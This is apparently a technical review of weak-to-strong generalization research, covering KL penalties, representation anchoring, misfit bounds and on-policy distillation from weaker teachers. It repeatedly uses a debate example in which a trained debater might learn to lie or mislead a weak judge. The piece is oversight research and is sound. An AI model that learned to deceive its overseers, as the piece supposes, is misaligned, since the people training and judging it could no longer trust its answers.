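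The comparison isn't entirely even, because P(IK) requires some correct labels, though these can come from other tasks. Lang and colleagues trained the predictor on three datasets in turn, and the student's accuracy on SciQ was between 89.8% and 90.7%, compared with 88.1% for plain fine-tuning. People had already answered all the questions in these datasets. A developer who uses debate because nobody can check the answers would have to assume that the student can also judge its own knowledge on much harder questions.

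The equivalent change to a reference penalty would be to lift it on questions that the student can answer. This would fix the maths example, since a student that knows the answer is 17 could give it without a penalty. But a model can only lie about something it has a belief about, so lifting the penalty wherever the student knows the truth would remove the protection against lying on exactly the questions where the student could lie. P(IK) predicts whether the student can answer correctly, but doesn't indicate whether it will choose to.

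### Anchoring the student to its own earlier self

The 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning workshop paper *Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* argues that a student overfits to a weak teacher's mistakes because learning from weak supervision implicitly regularises the student toward the teacher's policy (the probabilities it gives to different outputs). On this view, training on weak labels already includes an implicit penalty for departing from a weak reference model.

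Yao and colleagues point out a link between cross-entropy and forward KL. Because of this link, the loss on soft labels pulls the student toward the weak model, with no reward term to offset that pull.

The paper's proposed remedy, EVE, has the student write its own answers and the weaker teacher evaluate them. It then regularises the student toward the student's own reference policy rather than the teacher's. The paper claims that its method significantly outperforms existing ones and copes better with unreliable feedback than plain fine-tuning and label refinement do. The arrangement is close to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a weak model as the judge and an earlier version of the strong model as the reference.

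*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence for anchoring a strong student to itself. The researchers trained reward models on weak preference labels from one dataset, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality (helpfulness or harmlessness). Students that did well on the original dataset often did poorly on the others. The researchers suspected that training on weak labels had replaced general features learned in pretraining with features specific to that dataset.

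Their method, Representation Anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model as it was before this training. A language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, for every token that it reads. The method compares the student's hidden states with those of the frozen copy and penalises the difference:

loss = loss on weak labels + λ · average squared distance between hidden states

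The comparison covers only the tokens of the two responses and, by default, only the model's last layer. Le and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models, with supervisors of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. The table shows how many percentage points the Llama student gained over its supervisor after training on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets. The other two columns show results on datasets that neither model had trained on.

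| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Confidence loss | −2.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty for changing the pretrained weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Representation Anchoring | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

On the original dataset, Representation Anchoring beat plain fine-tuning in eleven of the twelve combinations of model family and training dataset, and tied in the other. It also did better in 18 of the 24 transfers to another dataset. In one exception, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 ended up 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, while plain fine-tuning left the student almost level with it.

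The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on the original dataset in six of the twelve combinations and did worse in the other six. Some of the PGR figures, including one of 1,537.5% for the confidence loss, are close to meaningless because the supervisor was almost as accurate as the ceiling, so the gains in percentage points are a better guide.

Burns and colleagues had earlier tried to limit how much a student changes, using methods that included stronger weight decay and low-rank updates, which restrict training to a small set of possible changes. They found no significant improvement. The newer results don't necessarily contradict this, since their tests used the same kind of data the students had trained on. In the HelpSteer3 experiment, tighter low-rank updates lowered the student's gain on the original dataset from 1.7 to 1.5 points but increased its gains on the two unfamiliar ones.

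A light anchor also worked better than a heavy one. Le and colleagues trained the Llama student on HelpSteer3 with λ set to 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the results improved each time the penalty became smaller. Plain fine-tuning, where λ is zero, did worse than training with λ at 0.0001. Some anchoring was therefore useful, but too much kept the student from learning the task, even though the anchor was as capable as the student.

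This kind of anchor also leaves a reward model more room to change than a KL penalty leaves a debater. A reward model turns its last hidden state into a score with a separate set of weights, which can change even if the hidden states stay fixed. A KL penalty restricts the output probabilities directly. If a developer fixed both the final hidden states and the output layer of a text-writing model, its token probabilities would be fixed too. Le and colleagues found that their reward models were better at picking the best of four responses, but they left training a model by reinforcement learning to future work.

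In the debate example, both methods would use an earlier version of the strong model as the reference instead of the older model. That version probably gives the answer 17 a probability above 10%, so the penalty would limit accuracy less. But the developer chose the older model because there was good reason to think it honest. If the strong model already tended to mislead before debate training, anchoring it to that earlier version would help preserve the tendency. In EVE's arrangement, the older model could still be the judge, but its ignorance might lead it to reward wrong answers.

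### Capping the total influence of the weak model

Even if each weak label is given less weight, the student will eventually learn the supervisor's mistakes if enough labels push it toward them. A developer could address this by capping the labels' total weight, with each new label counting for less than the one before.

Suppose a student starts with odds of 100 to 1 favouring a task's true rule over the supervisor's flawed version. On questions where the two rules give different answers, each weak label supports the flawed one. If every label doubles the odds in favour of the flawed rule, seven labels multiply them by 128 and the student switches to it. Suppose instead that the first label doubles the odds, the second multiplies them by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on. However many labels the student sees, they multiply the odds by no more than 4, so the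 true rule remains favoured by at least 25 to 1.

The bound on the weak labels' influence has to reflect how reliable those labels are. If it is too low, a student that starts with the wrong rule will never learn the right one. The idea is also only a sketch, because a neural network doesn't store explicit probabilities for competing rules, and it isn't clear how to measure a single label's influence on the network. Lowering the learning rate would slow the student's imitation of the weak model but not stop it.

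A KL penalty with a fixed β already limits how closely the student is trained to imitate the reference. The student may get better at matching the reference as training continues, but the policy that scores highest is a compromise between reward and reference, and β sets where that compromise lies. With weak labels alone, perfect imitation scores highest. A developer could lower β during training, which would let a reliable reward correct more of the reference model's mistakes. But the penalty would then be weakest late in training, when the debaters are most skilled and, according to Irving and colleagues, may have forgotten how to expose a lie.

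## What closeness to a weak model guarantees and what it rules out

A developer can measure how far a trained student is from its weak supervisor without knowing any correct answers. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that distance. This result gives a mathematical explanation for weak-to-strong generalization, but it depends on the student being unable to copy the supervisor, and a strong language model can probably copy a weaker one quite well. A student that samples its answers can't be much more accurate than a weak model if their probabilities barely differ.

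### Why the closest student can beat the weak model

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a number, with errors measured as mean squared error. They call the disagreement that remains between student and weak model after training the misfit, and they proved that

student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

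The proof makes three assumptions about the student and none about the weak model. The student must be able to represent the correct answers exactly. The set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Training must find the function in that set that is closest to the weak model. A student that keeps its pretrained network fixed and learns only a final linear layer satisfies the convexity assumption, because a weighted average of two linear functions is also linear.

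Suppose two equally likely inputs both have a correct value of 0.8. The weak model predicts 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, and the student can only give the same number for both. The number closest to the weak model's predictions is 0.7. The weak model's mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.09)/2, or 0.05, the misfit is 0.04 and the student's error is 0.01. The student can't reproduce the difference between the weak model's two predictions, but that difference is a mistake, since the correct values are the same.

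The general proof is short. Let w, s and f be the predictions of the weak model, the student and the correct function, and let E be the average over inputs. Then

E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − f)]

The left side is the weak model's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. The result follows if the last term isn't negative. To see why it can't be, move the student a small fraction t of the way toward the correct function. Convexity means that the student could have learned this new function too, and its squared distance from the weak model is

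E(w − s)² + 2t · E[(w − s)(s − f)] + t² · E(s − f)²

The middle term can't be negative. If it were, a small enough step would bring the student closer to the weak model, because t² shrinks faster than t, and the student is already as close as it can get. Geometrically, the student is the projection of the weak model onto the set, and the inequality is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Li and Cai's division of a supervisor's error into copyable and uncopyable parts has the same geometry. When the student can represent the correct answers, the uncopyable part is the misfit.

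### When misfit is damage

The first assumption matters. If the weak model in the example is exactly right, the correct values are 0.9 and 0.5. The student still settles on 0.7 and the misfit is still 0.04, but the student's error is now 0.04, while the weak model's is zero. As in Li and Cai's examples, the predictions alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

Charikar and colleagues tested both situations on 100 artificial tasks with small neural networks. When a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one, the gain was almost equal to the misfit, and when they swapped the roles, so was the loss. The larger network became the weaker one when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. It then learned worse features than the two-layer network, and training it on the smaller network's labels made it less accurate than its supervisor.

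They also proved a version for students that can only approximate the correct answers and see limited data. This version adds error terms, one of which grows with the square root of ε, the lowest error the student could reach with correct labels. If ε is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so even a small failure of the first assumption can cancel out a sizeable guarantee.

Their tests on predicting the properties of molecules show how much this can matter. They trained students on labels from eight weak models and ranked the students by the weak model's error minus the misfit, which would be an upper limit on the student's error if the assumptions held. On a dataset called Lipop, the top-ranked student was the best, but its error was 1.07, above the supposed limit of 0.90. On ESOL, the limit for the best student was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and its actual error was 1.39.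 On FreeSolv, the top-ranked student had an error of 5.00, while the best had 3.84. The ranking can still be useful, but computing it requires the weak model's true error, so the developer needs some correct answers.

### The same result for reverse KL

Language models produce probabilities, so squared error isn't the natural measure for them. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to a family of measures called Bregman divergences, which includes both squared error and KL divergence. For KL, the student has to minimise KL(student || weak). This is reverse KL, the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. The guarantee becomes

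KL(truth || student) ≤ KL(truth || weak) − KL(student || weak)

where "truth" is the true probability of each class and every term is an average over inputs. The assumptions are the same as before. The proof also has the same form, because for any one input

KL(f || w) = KL(f || s) + KL(s || w) + Σ (f − s) · ln(s/w)

with the sum running over the classes. Averaged over inputs, that sum is the rate at which KL(student || weak) changes as the student starts to move toward the truth. At the closest point in a convex set, the rate can't be negative.

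Take the two inputs again, and let the numbers be probabilities of "yes". The truth is 0.8 on both, the weak model gives 0.9 and 0.5, and the student must give the same probability for both. The constant that minimises reverse KL is 0.75. Its odds of 3 to 1 are the geometric mean of the weak model's odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The divergences, in nats, are:

| | First input | Second input | Average |
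|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model's error, KL(truth \|\| weak) | 0.044 | 0.193 | 0.119 |
| Misfit, KL(student \|\| weak) | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.112 |
| Student's error, KL(truth \|\| student) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The misfit accounts for the whole improvement, since 0.119 − 0.112 = 0.007.

The inequality fails if one simply replaces reverse KL with forward KL. A student that minimised forward KL would predict 0.7, the average of the weak model's probabilities, and its error would be 0.026. This is far below the weak model's error of 0.119, but subtracting the forward misfit of 0.102 from 0.119 gives a bound of 0.017, which the student's error exceeds.

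Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that a lower KL error doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In this example, the student's KL error is 94% lower than the weak model's. Yet if each model answers by sampling from its own probabilities, the chance of a correct answer rises only from 62% for the weak model to 65% for the student. Even sampling from the true probabilities would give only 68%, because the correct answer is uncertain.

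### A student that can copy gains nothing

If the student can instead give a different probability for each input, it gets closest to the weak model by copying its 0.9 and 0.5. The misfit and the guaranteed gain are then both zero, and the student is no more accurate than the weak model, even though it could have given the correct 0.8 on both inputs. The guarantee therefore helps most when the student happens to be unable to reproduce the weak model's errors but can still give the correct probabilities.

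This plausibly describes a large network in which only the final layer is trained, but it is a less plausible description of a strong language model in which training can change every weight. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, note that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains by updating the network's features than by training only a linear layer. The misfit theorem can't easily explain this difference, because a student that can change all its weights should be better at copying its supervisor. Short training on limited data is a more likely explanation, but the theorem assumes that training continues until the student is as close as possible to its supervisor.

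Moniri and Hassani analysed a case in which the student can copy its teacher perfectly and still beat it. Both models are linear, use the same features, and are trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights so that the model fits less noise. If the teacher's penalty was too small, the teacher has fitted some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable ridge penalty can often undo part of that. If the teacher's penalty was optimal or larger, a student with a ridge penalty never does better. A student can beat an optimally tuned teacher only with a different kind of penalty that suits the task better, such as one that penalises some weights more than others.

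So a student that can copy the weak model needs something else, such as a reward, to keep it from doing so. But once a reward moves the student away from the closest point, the misfit theorem no longer applies, and a larger misfit may mean a worse student. If a mistaken judge pushes the constant student in the example from 0.75 to 0.95, the misfit more than doubles, to 0.256 nats, and the student's error rises to 0.140, higher than the weak model's 0.119.

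### Making a classifier convex

Convexity is harder to satisfy for probabilities than for plain numbers. A standard classifier converts the output of its final linear layer into probabilities, and averaging two such classifiers usually doesn't produce another of the same form. Yao and colleagues independently proved the same inequality for reverse KL and present last-layer fine-tuning as a case it covers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that convexity fails in that case and offer a workaround.

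They attach k output layers, or heads, to the strong model's fixed features and train the heads together with weights for averaging their probabilities. As k grows, the student's possible outputs come closer to forming a convex set. With c classes, the extra term in the inequality is proportional to √(c/k). With 100 heads, √(c/k) is 0.14 for 2 classes and 3.2 for 1,000 classes, though the constant that multiplies it is unknown.

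In artificial tasks with 100 heads and between 2 and 100 classes, the gain nearly equaled the misfit, with more scatter at 100 classes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also used GPT-2 to supervise its three larger versions on four language datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. On every dataset except BoolQ, accuracy never fell as the students got larger.

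But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem rules out when the student can represent the truth. These students couldn't represent it, as they had a noticeable loss even after training on correct labels. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best strong model, which by construction the student could represent, the misfit was much closer to the gain. This supports the theorem, but on the true labels the misfit overstated how much the students had improved.

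They also tried 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. The difference between misfit and gain shrank as they added heads, but changed little beyond a certain point. The exception was ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, where 100 heads may be far too few. Although the theorem concerns a convex set, minimising reverse KL over many heads is not a convex problem, so training may not find the closest student.

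### Reverse against forward KL on preference labels

Yao and colleagues compared the two directions without the extra heads. Each student trained for one epoch on 4,000 weak labels to predict which of two replies people had preferred, for either harmlessness or helpfulness. Across six pairs of GPT-2 models and both datasets, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 comparisons. In 10 of the 12, a student trained with a reverse loss matched or beat its supervisor. Under the theorem's assumptions, we would expect this in all 12, but those assumptions probably don't hold for these models.

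The differences were small with newer models. The table gives accuracy on the harmlessness dataset, in percent, for three pairs of Qwen2.5 models.

| Supervisor and student | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B and 7B | 95.00 | 95.07 | 95.28 |
| 3B and 14B | 95.90 | 95.70 | 95.80 |
| 7B and 14B | 96.12 | 96.44 | 96.51 |

Reverse KL beat forward KL by 0.07 to 0.21 points. Cross-entropy and forward KL should in principle train identical students, yet their results differ by up to 0.32 points. In two of the three pairs, that difference is larger than the advantage of reverse KL. These runs are therefore weak evidence that reversing the KL direction helps.

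The effect was much clearer when Yao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the weak labels by swapping the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies in some examples. Each cell below gives the student's accuracy with forward KL, then with reverse KL.

| Labels swapped | GPT-2 Base to Medium | GPT-2 Base to Large | GPT-2 Medium to Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1 / 92.4 | 94.0 / 93.7 | 93.8 / 94.0 |
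| 20% | 86.3 / 91.3 | 92.3 / 94.2 | 92.9 / 93.9 |
| 30% | 81.7 / 90.0 | 91.3 / 92.2 | 91.7 / 92.9 |
| 40% | 72.8 / 80.6 | 84.8 / 91.4 | 85.9 / 88.7 |
| 50% | 54.0 / 45.4 | 30.6 / 35.2 | 30.0 / 27.4 |

With noise of up to 40%, reverse KL did better in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 8.4 points, but at 50% it did worse in two of three. Yao and colleagues suggest that when noise is very high, reverse KL can make a student overconfident in the wrong answer. Each figure comes from a single run. Random swaps are also easier to ignore than a real weak model's systematic mistakes.

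### How much more accurate a close student can be

The misfit theorem gives a minimum improvement, but there is also a maximum, which needs none of the theorem's assumptions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student's KL error can differ from its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of KL(weak || student). Training on weak labels reduces this divergence, so it also reduces the maximum improvement. When they trained students for more epochs, accuracy fell toward the supervisor's level, and GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than the small GPT-2 model that had labelled its data, which scored 90.95%.

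They don't give a value for the constant, so their bound can't tell a developer how many points of accuracy a given divergence allows. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, can. The probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. Let the event be "the model gives the correct answer". Averaging over questions, and using the fact that the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, gives

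student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy ≤ √(average KL / 2)

Accuracy here means the chance that a sampled answer is correct. The inequality holds for both forward and reverse KL, however the student was trained.

| Average KL per question, in nats | Largest possible gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.08 | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 2 | 100 points |

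From 2 nats upward, the inequality rules nothing out.

The actual gain is often well below this ceiling. A student can almost reach it if the weak model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 on every question, since raising that to 0.6 takes 0.0201 nats. In the debate example, the older model gives the correct answer, 17, a probability of 0.1, and 0.02 nats raises it to at most about 0.165, a gain of 6.5 points.

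The accuracy gain also depends on how the student spreads its divergence over questions. Suppose every question resembles that one, and the student either copies the older model or becomes certain of the correct answer. Becoming certain takes 2.30 nats on a question, so an average of 0.02 nats lets the student correct fewer than 1 question in 100, and its accuracy rises by about 0.8 points. Small shifts on many questions raise accuracy more than complete corrections on a few. The 0.02-nat limit is therefore much tighter than the 10-point ceiling suggests for a developer who wants a model to be right about things that the reference gets confidently wrong.

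Accuracy can rise much further when models always give their top answer instead of sampling. If the weak model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.49 on every yes-or-no question, its top answer is always wrong. A student that raises this probability to 0.51 is always right, yet its divergence from the weak model is only 0.0008 nats. Staying close to a weak reference that is wrong but nearly undecided therefore hardly limits the accuracy of the student's top answers. A limit on that accuracy has to come from how often the two models agree.

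Closeness also limits how much a student's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, can differ from its supervisor's. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a bound on this difference with no unknown constant. On two-class tasks, a student at a forward KL of 0.02 nats from its supervisor has an expected calibration error within about 0.14 of the supervisor's. This helps if the weak model is well calibrated, but a student that stays close to an overconfident weak model will inherit some of its overconfidence.

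### Budgets for answers and for whole responses

So far the KL has compared probabilities of answers. A penalty on a language model compares probabilities of whole responses, including every step of the argument that leads to the answer. The two are related by

KL(whole responses) = KL(answers) + average KL(wording, given the answer)

where the average is over the answers that the student gives. Neither term can be negative, so the KL over whole responses is always at least as large as the KL over the answers they contain. The same number of nats therefore restricts a student more when it applies to responses than when it applies to labels.

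Suppose a student may depart from its reference by an average of 0.5 nats per response. If it used all of this to change its answers, it could gain at most 50 points of accuracy. If changes in how it words its arguments use up 0.48 nats, only 0.02 are left for the answers, and it can gain at most 10 points.

The two divergences are equal only if the student, for each answer it gives, writes exactly as the weak model would when giving that answer. So the student can answer 17 more often with the least divergence by reproducing the arguments that occasionally lead the weak model to 17. Some of these arguments may have faulty steps and reach 17 by luck. A student that replaces them with a sound proof moves further from the weak model, even though its answer is the same. This is a problem for debate, where an opponent attacks the argument and the judge may reject a correct answer because the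 argument for it is bad.

It also matters whether divergence is measured per token or over the whole response. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token argument diverges from the reference by 10 nats, which is far too much for Pinsker's inequality to limit accuracy at all. Keeping the total for 500 tokens to 0.02 nats would require an average of 0.00004 nats per token. Setting β doesn't fix either the per-token or the total divergence in advance, because the student will move further from the reference if doing so earns more reward.

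## Training a strong model to match a weaker model's token probabilities

Without the reward, the penalised objective would only pull the model toward the reference model. On-policy distillation trains a student in essentially this way, usually to pass skills from a better model, the teacher, to a worse one. In 2026, several research groups tried it with teachers smaller than their students. Their results give some idea of how a weak reference would affect a strong model if β were so high that the reward hardly mattered.

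### How on-policy distillation works

The student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then processes that answer, and at each position both models give probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the student to reduce the reverse KL between the two sets of probabilities, and the loop starts again with a new answer:

loss = average, over the student's answers, of the sum over tokens of KL(student || teacher)

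The teacher doesn't write any of the text. Qwen models choose from roughly 150,000 tokens at each position, so researchers usually compare probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Yu and colleagues used the teacher's 32 most likely tokens.

Suppose the student has reached the point in the maths problem where it states its answer. It gives 17 a probability of 0.5, 12 a probability of 0.4 and a third answer, 15, a probability of 0.1. A weaker teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The gradient of reverse KL, which *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* sets out, shows how a training step pushes on each token's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability:

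push = student's probability · [KL − ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)]

The KL is about 0.23 nats, so the push is −0.34 for 17, +0.32 for 12 and +0.02 for 15. Training lowers the probability of the right answer, 17, until it reaches the teacher's 0.2. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that the same is true at every position. If the student can reproduce the teacher's probabilities, the loss is lowest when it does.

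### What happens when the teacher is weaker

Yu and colleagues warn that distilling directly from a weaker teacher limits the student to the teacher's level and degrades the general ability it already has. The best evidence for the limit is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The student, R1-Distill-7B, was a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a US maths contest with 30 problems. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%, erasing its lead over the teacher.

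This result comes from one pair of models on one contest, and the drop equals two problems, although the scores average 32 attempts at each problem. The other experiments used teachers that were smaller than the student but better at the task, because they had already been trained on it with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Teacher and student | Tasks | Student before | Teacher | Student after plain distillation |
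|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng: 1.5B and 7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 51.3 | about 50 |
| Yu: 4B and 8B | Maths | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Yu: 4B and 8B | Code | 57.6 | 61.5 | 58.7 |
| Park: 4B and 8B | Maths | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Park: 4B and 8B | Logic and puzzles | 5.0 | 44.7 | 42.8 |
| Park: 8B and 14B | Code | 27.7 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

In every row, the student finished within 3 points of its teacher, whether it started above or below. The results from Park and colleagues are averages over five checkpoints, so they include students early in training. On maths and puzzles, their distilled students improved quickly and then levelled off near the teacher's accuracy, while students trained by reinforcement learning alone improved more slowly but didn't level off there. The evidence is fairly consistent with a ceiling near the teacher's level, but only the first row shows a more accurate student's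 accuracy falling towards its teacher's.

The teacher's accuracy isn't a strict ceiling, either, because a student trained to match its teacher on maths problems can outscore it on another subject. Yu and colleagues also tested their maths student on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 54.4%, compared with 51.8% for its teacher and 38.9% for the student before training.

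The claim about general ability has much less support. The student's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 26.3% to 25.9%, which is too small a change to mean much. The choice of learning rate could easily matter more. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* trained students with 1 billion parameters to match teachers with 8 billion and tested them on seven unrelated benchmarks. Average scores changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Those teachers were stronger than their students, so this kind of loss can happen without a weak teacher.

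Students also pick up habits that have little to do with accuracy. Park and colleagues compared writing style on AIME 2024 using 101 features, grouped into connectives, modality, grammar, punctuation, and sentence and paragraph structure. In all five groups, the distilled student was closer to its smaller teacher than to a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. A model anchored to an honest reference would probably pick up the reference's style too.

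### Adding the weak model's improvement

Feng and colleagues avoid the ceiling by transferring what the weak model learned instead of everything it does. Their method, Direct-OPD, compares the weak model with an earlier version of itself:

weak model's change = ln(probability after its training / probability before its training)

Suppose the weak model in the example gave 17 a probability of 0.1 before its own reinforcement learning, which doubled it to 0.2. Multiplying each of the strong model's probabilities by the weak model's corresponding factor, then rescaling them to add up to 1, gives the last column below.

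| Token | Weak model before | Weak model after | Factor | Strong model | Strong model after copying | Strong model after adding the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Even after training, the weak model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the correct one, 17, and a student that copied it would be too. But training did make the weak model more likely to answer 17, and adding that change to the strong model raises its probability of answering 17 from 0.5 to 0.69.

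The change can also be in the wrong direction on a particular question. If training had instead left the weak model with probabilities of 0.05 for 17, 0.85 for 12 and 0.10 for 15, adding the change would lower the strong model's probability for 17 to 0.32. That is still better than copying the weak model, which would lower it to 0.05.

The justification comes from the exact solution to the penalised objective, which multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. Taking logarithms gives

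ln(trained policy / reference) = reward/β − a constant for each prompt

The change between the two weak models therefore contains the reward that trained the weaker one, up to a scale and a constant. Direct-OPD uses it to train the strong model, with the strong model's own starting point as the reference:

maximise E[weak model's change] − α · KL(student || student's starting point)

In the table, the same factors raise the probability of 17 from 0.1 to 0.2 when applied to the weak model, and from 0.5 to 0.69 when applied to the strong one. The reward is identical, so the difference comes entirely from the reference model. A larger reward relative to β could still bring a model anchored to the weak reference up to 0.69.

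The derivation assumes that the weak model's training included a KL penalty and reached the best possible policy. Feng and colleagues set the penalty to zero when they trained their own weak models, as did the developers of the experts in Yu and colleagues' experiments. In these cases the change shows what training altered but measures the reward only loosely.

Direct-OPD improved accuracy in Feng and colleagues' tests. R1-Distill-7B rose from 56.7% to 63.1% on AIME 2024 with the same weak teacher, whereas training it to match that teacher's probabilities had lowered its score to about 50%. Qwen3-4B, which started more than 20 points above the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

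The method depends on the weak models giving sensible probabilities to text that neither of them wrote. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.8% after 40 training steps with answers limited to about 2,000 tokens, and 45.6% with a limit of about 6,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that late in a long answer, the text is unlike anything the small models would write, so the difference between their probabilities becomes large but unreliable. A weak reference model could have a similar problem with a long argument in a debate, because its probabilities late in the argument may depend more on how unfamiliar the text is than on its content.

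### Adding the difference between two weak models

Yu and colleagues apply the same idea through a new target for distillation. They take the logits of the strong model and add the difference between those of two weaker ones:

target = softmax(strong model's logits + α · (better weak model's logits − worse weak model's logits))

Softmax converts logits into probabilities. The student then trains to match this target by ordinary on-policy distillation. With α at 1 and the two weak models from the example, the target probability for 17 is again 0.69. Direct-OPD has the same ideal solution for a single token when its penalty coefficient is 1, although the two methods train the student differently.

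The better weak model can be a separate model rather than a later version of the worse one. In the experiment most relevant to a weak reference, Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B without any extra training. These averaged 14.9% and 1.7% on four maths tests. The student, Qwen3-8B, improved from 17.0% to 23.0%, even though it started out better than both. Nearly half of the gain came from one test, where the student rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. On code, the average rose by only 1.2 points. Yu and colleagues don't report what happens when the student simply copies the untrained 4B model, which would have been a second test of the ceiling.

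In another version, a single 4B model supplied both sets of logits, one after seeing a hint with a correct solution and the other after seeing a hint with a wrong one. The student gained 1.4 points on maths. This method needs a correct solution to every training problem, which a developer who relies on debate may not have.

When the better weak model was a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning, the student reached 51.8% on maths, compared with 46.5% under plain distillation and 48.8% for the 4B model itself. However, the student did worse than under plain distillation when α, which sets the amount of change, was small, and its scores declined on most benchmarks when α was too large.

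*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2025), by Zhu, He and colleagues, is an earlier form of this idea. Feng and colleagues consider it the closest work to their own and say it uses the reward implicit in a weak aligned model to steer a stronger one.

This suggests another use for the honest older model. If training had made it more honest, and the developer still had the version from before that training, the difference between the two versions could be used as a reward for the strong model. The strong model could then still use knowledge that the older one lacks. But Feng and colleagues tested only maths, and Yu and colleagues trained on maths and code, so neither paper shows that a change toward honesty would transfer. Both methods also anchor the student to its own starting point, so only the transferred change would counteract any tendency to mislead that the student already had.

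### Letting the reward decide where to go

Direct-OPD and Yu and colleagues' method rely entirely on what the weak models learned, so they can't reward a good strategy that those models never found. Park and colleagues bring back a reward, from a program that checks answers or runs code, and use the weak model only to adjust the student's updates. Their method, On-Policy Reverse Distillation, computes the usual reinforcement learning gradient on the logits and strengthens the part that lies along the direction of the weak model's change:

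new gradient = gradient + λ · (part of the gradient along the weak model's change)

Suppose the student in the example answers 17, the program marks it correct, and the size of the resulting update is set to 1. The ordinary gradient pushes the logits of 17, 12 and 15 by +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. The weak model's change is proportional to +1, 0 and −1, and the part of the gradient along this direction is +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Park and colleagues use λ = 0.5, which adds half of that part, so the pushes become +0.65, −0.4 and −0.25 and the push toward 17 is 30% stronger.

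The formula gives the same update if the weak model's change is reversed. If the weak model's training had made 17 less likely by the same factor, its change would be proportional to −1, 0 and +1, but the part of the gradient along this direction would still be +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Early in training, Park and colleagues reduce the extra push when the weak model's change opposes the gradient, but they phase out this reduction. From then on, the weak model helps determine which differences between tokens the student learns about fastest, and the reward determines which way the student moves.

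This explains how a student can become much more accurate than its teacher. On a set of logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, one 4B teacher was right 29% of the time, while the 8B student trained with it reached about 88%. Averaged over the five checkpoints, the method scored 51.9% on maths and 55.2% on logic and puzzles, compared with 39.4% and 42.8% for plain distillation. The difference on code was smaller, 40.1% compared with 38.5%.

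The method would do little to keep a debater honest. Park and colleagues show that, for a given answer, their adjusted gradient is zero only when the original gradient is. They intend this to ensure that the weak teacher can't keep the student from reaching the best policy under the reward. But if lying were the best way to persuade a judge, the teacher wouldn't keep the student from learning to lie either.

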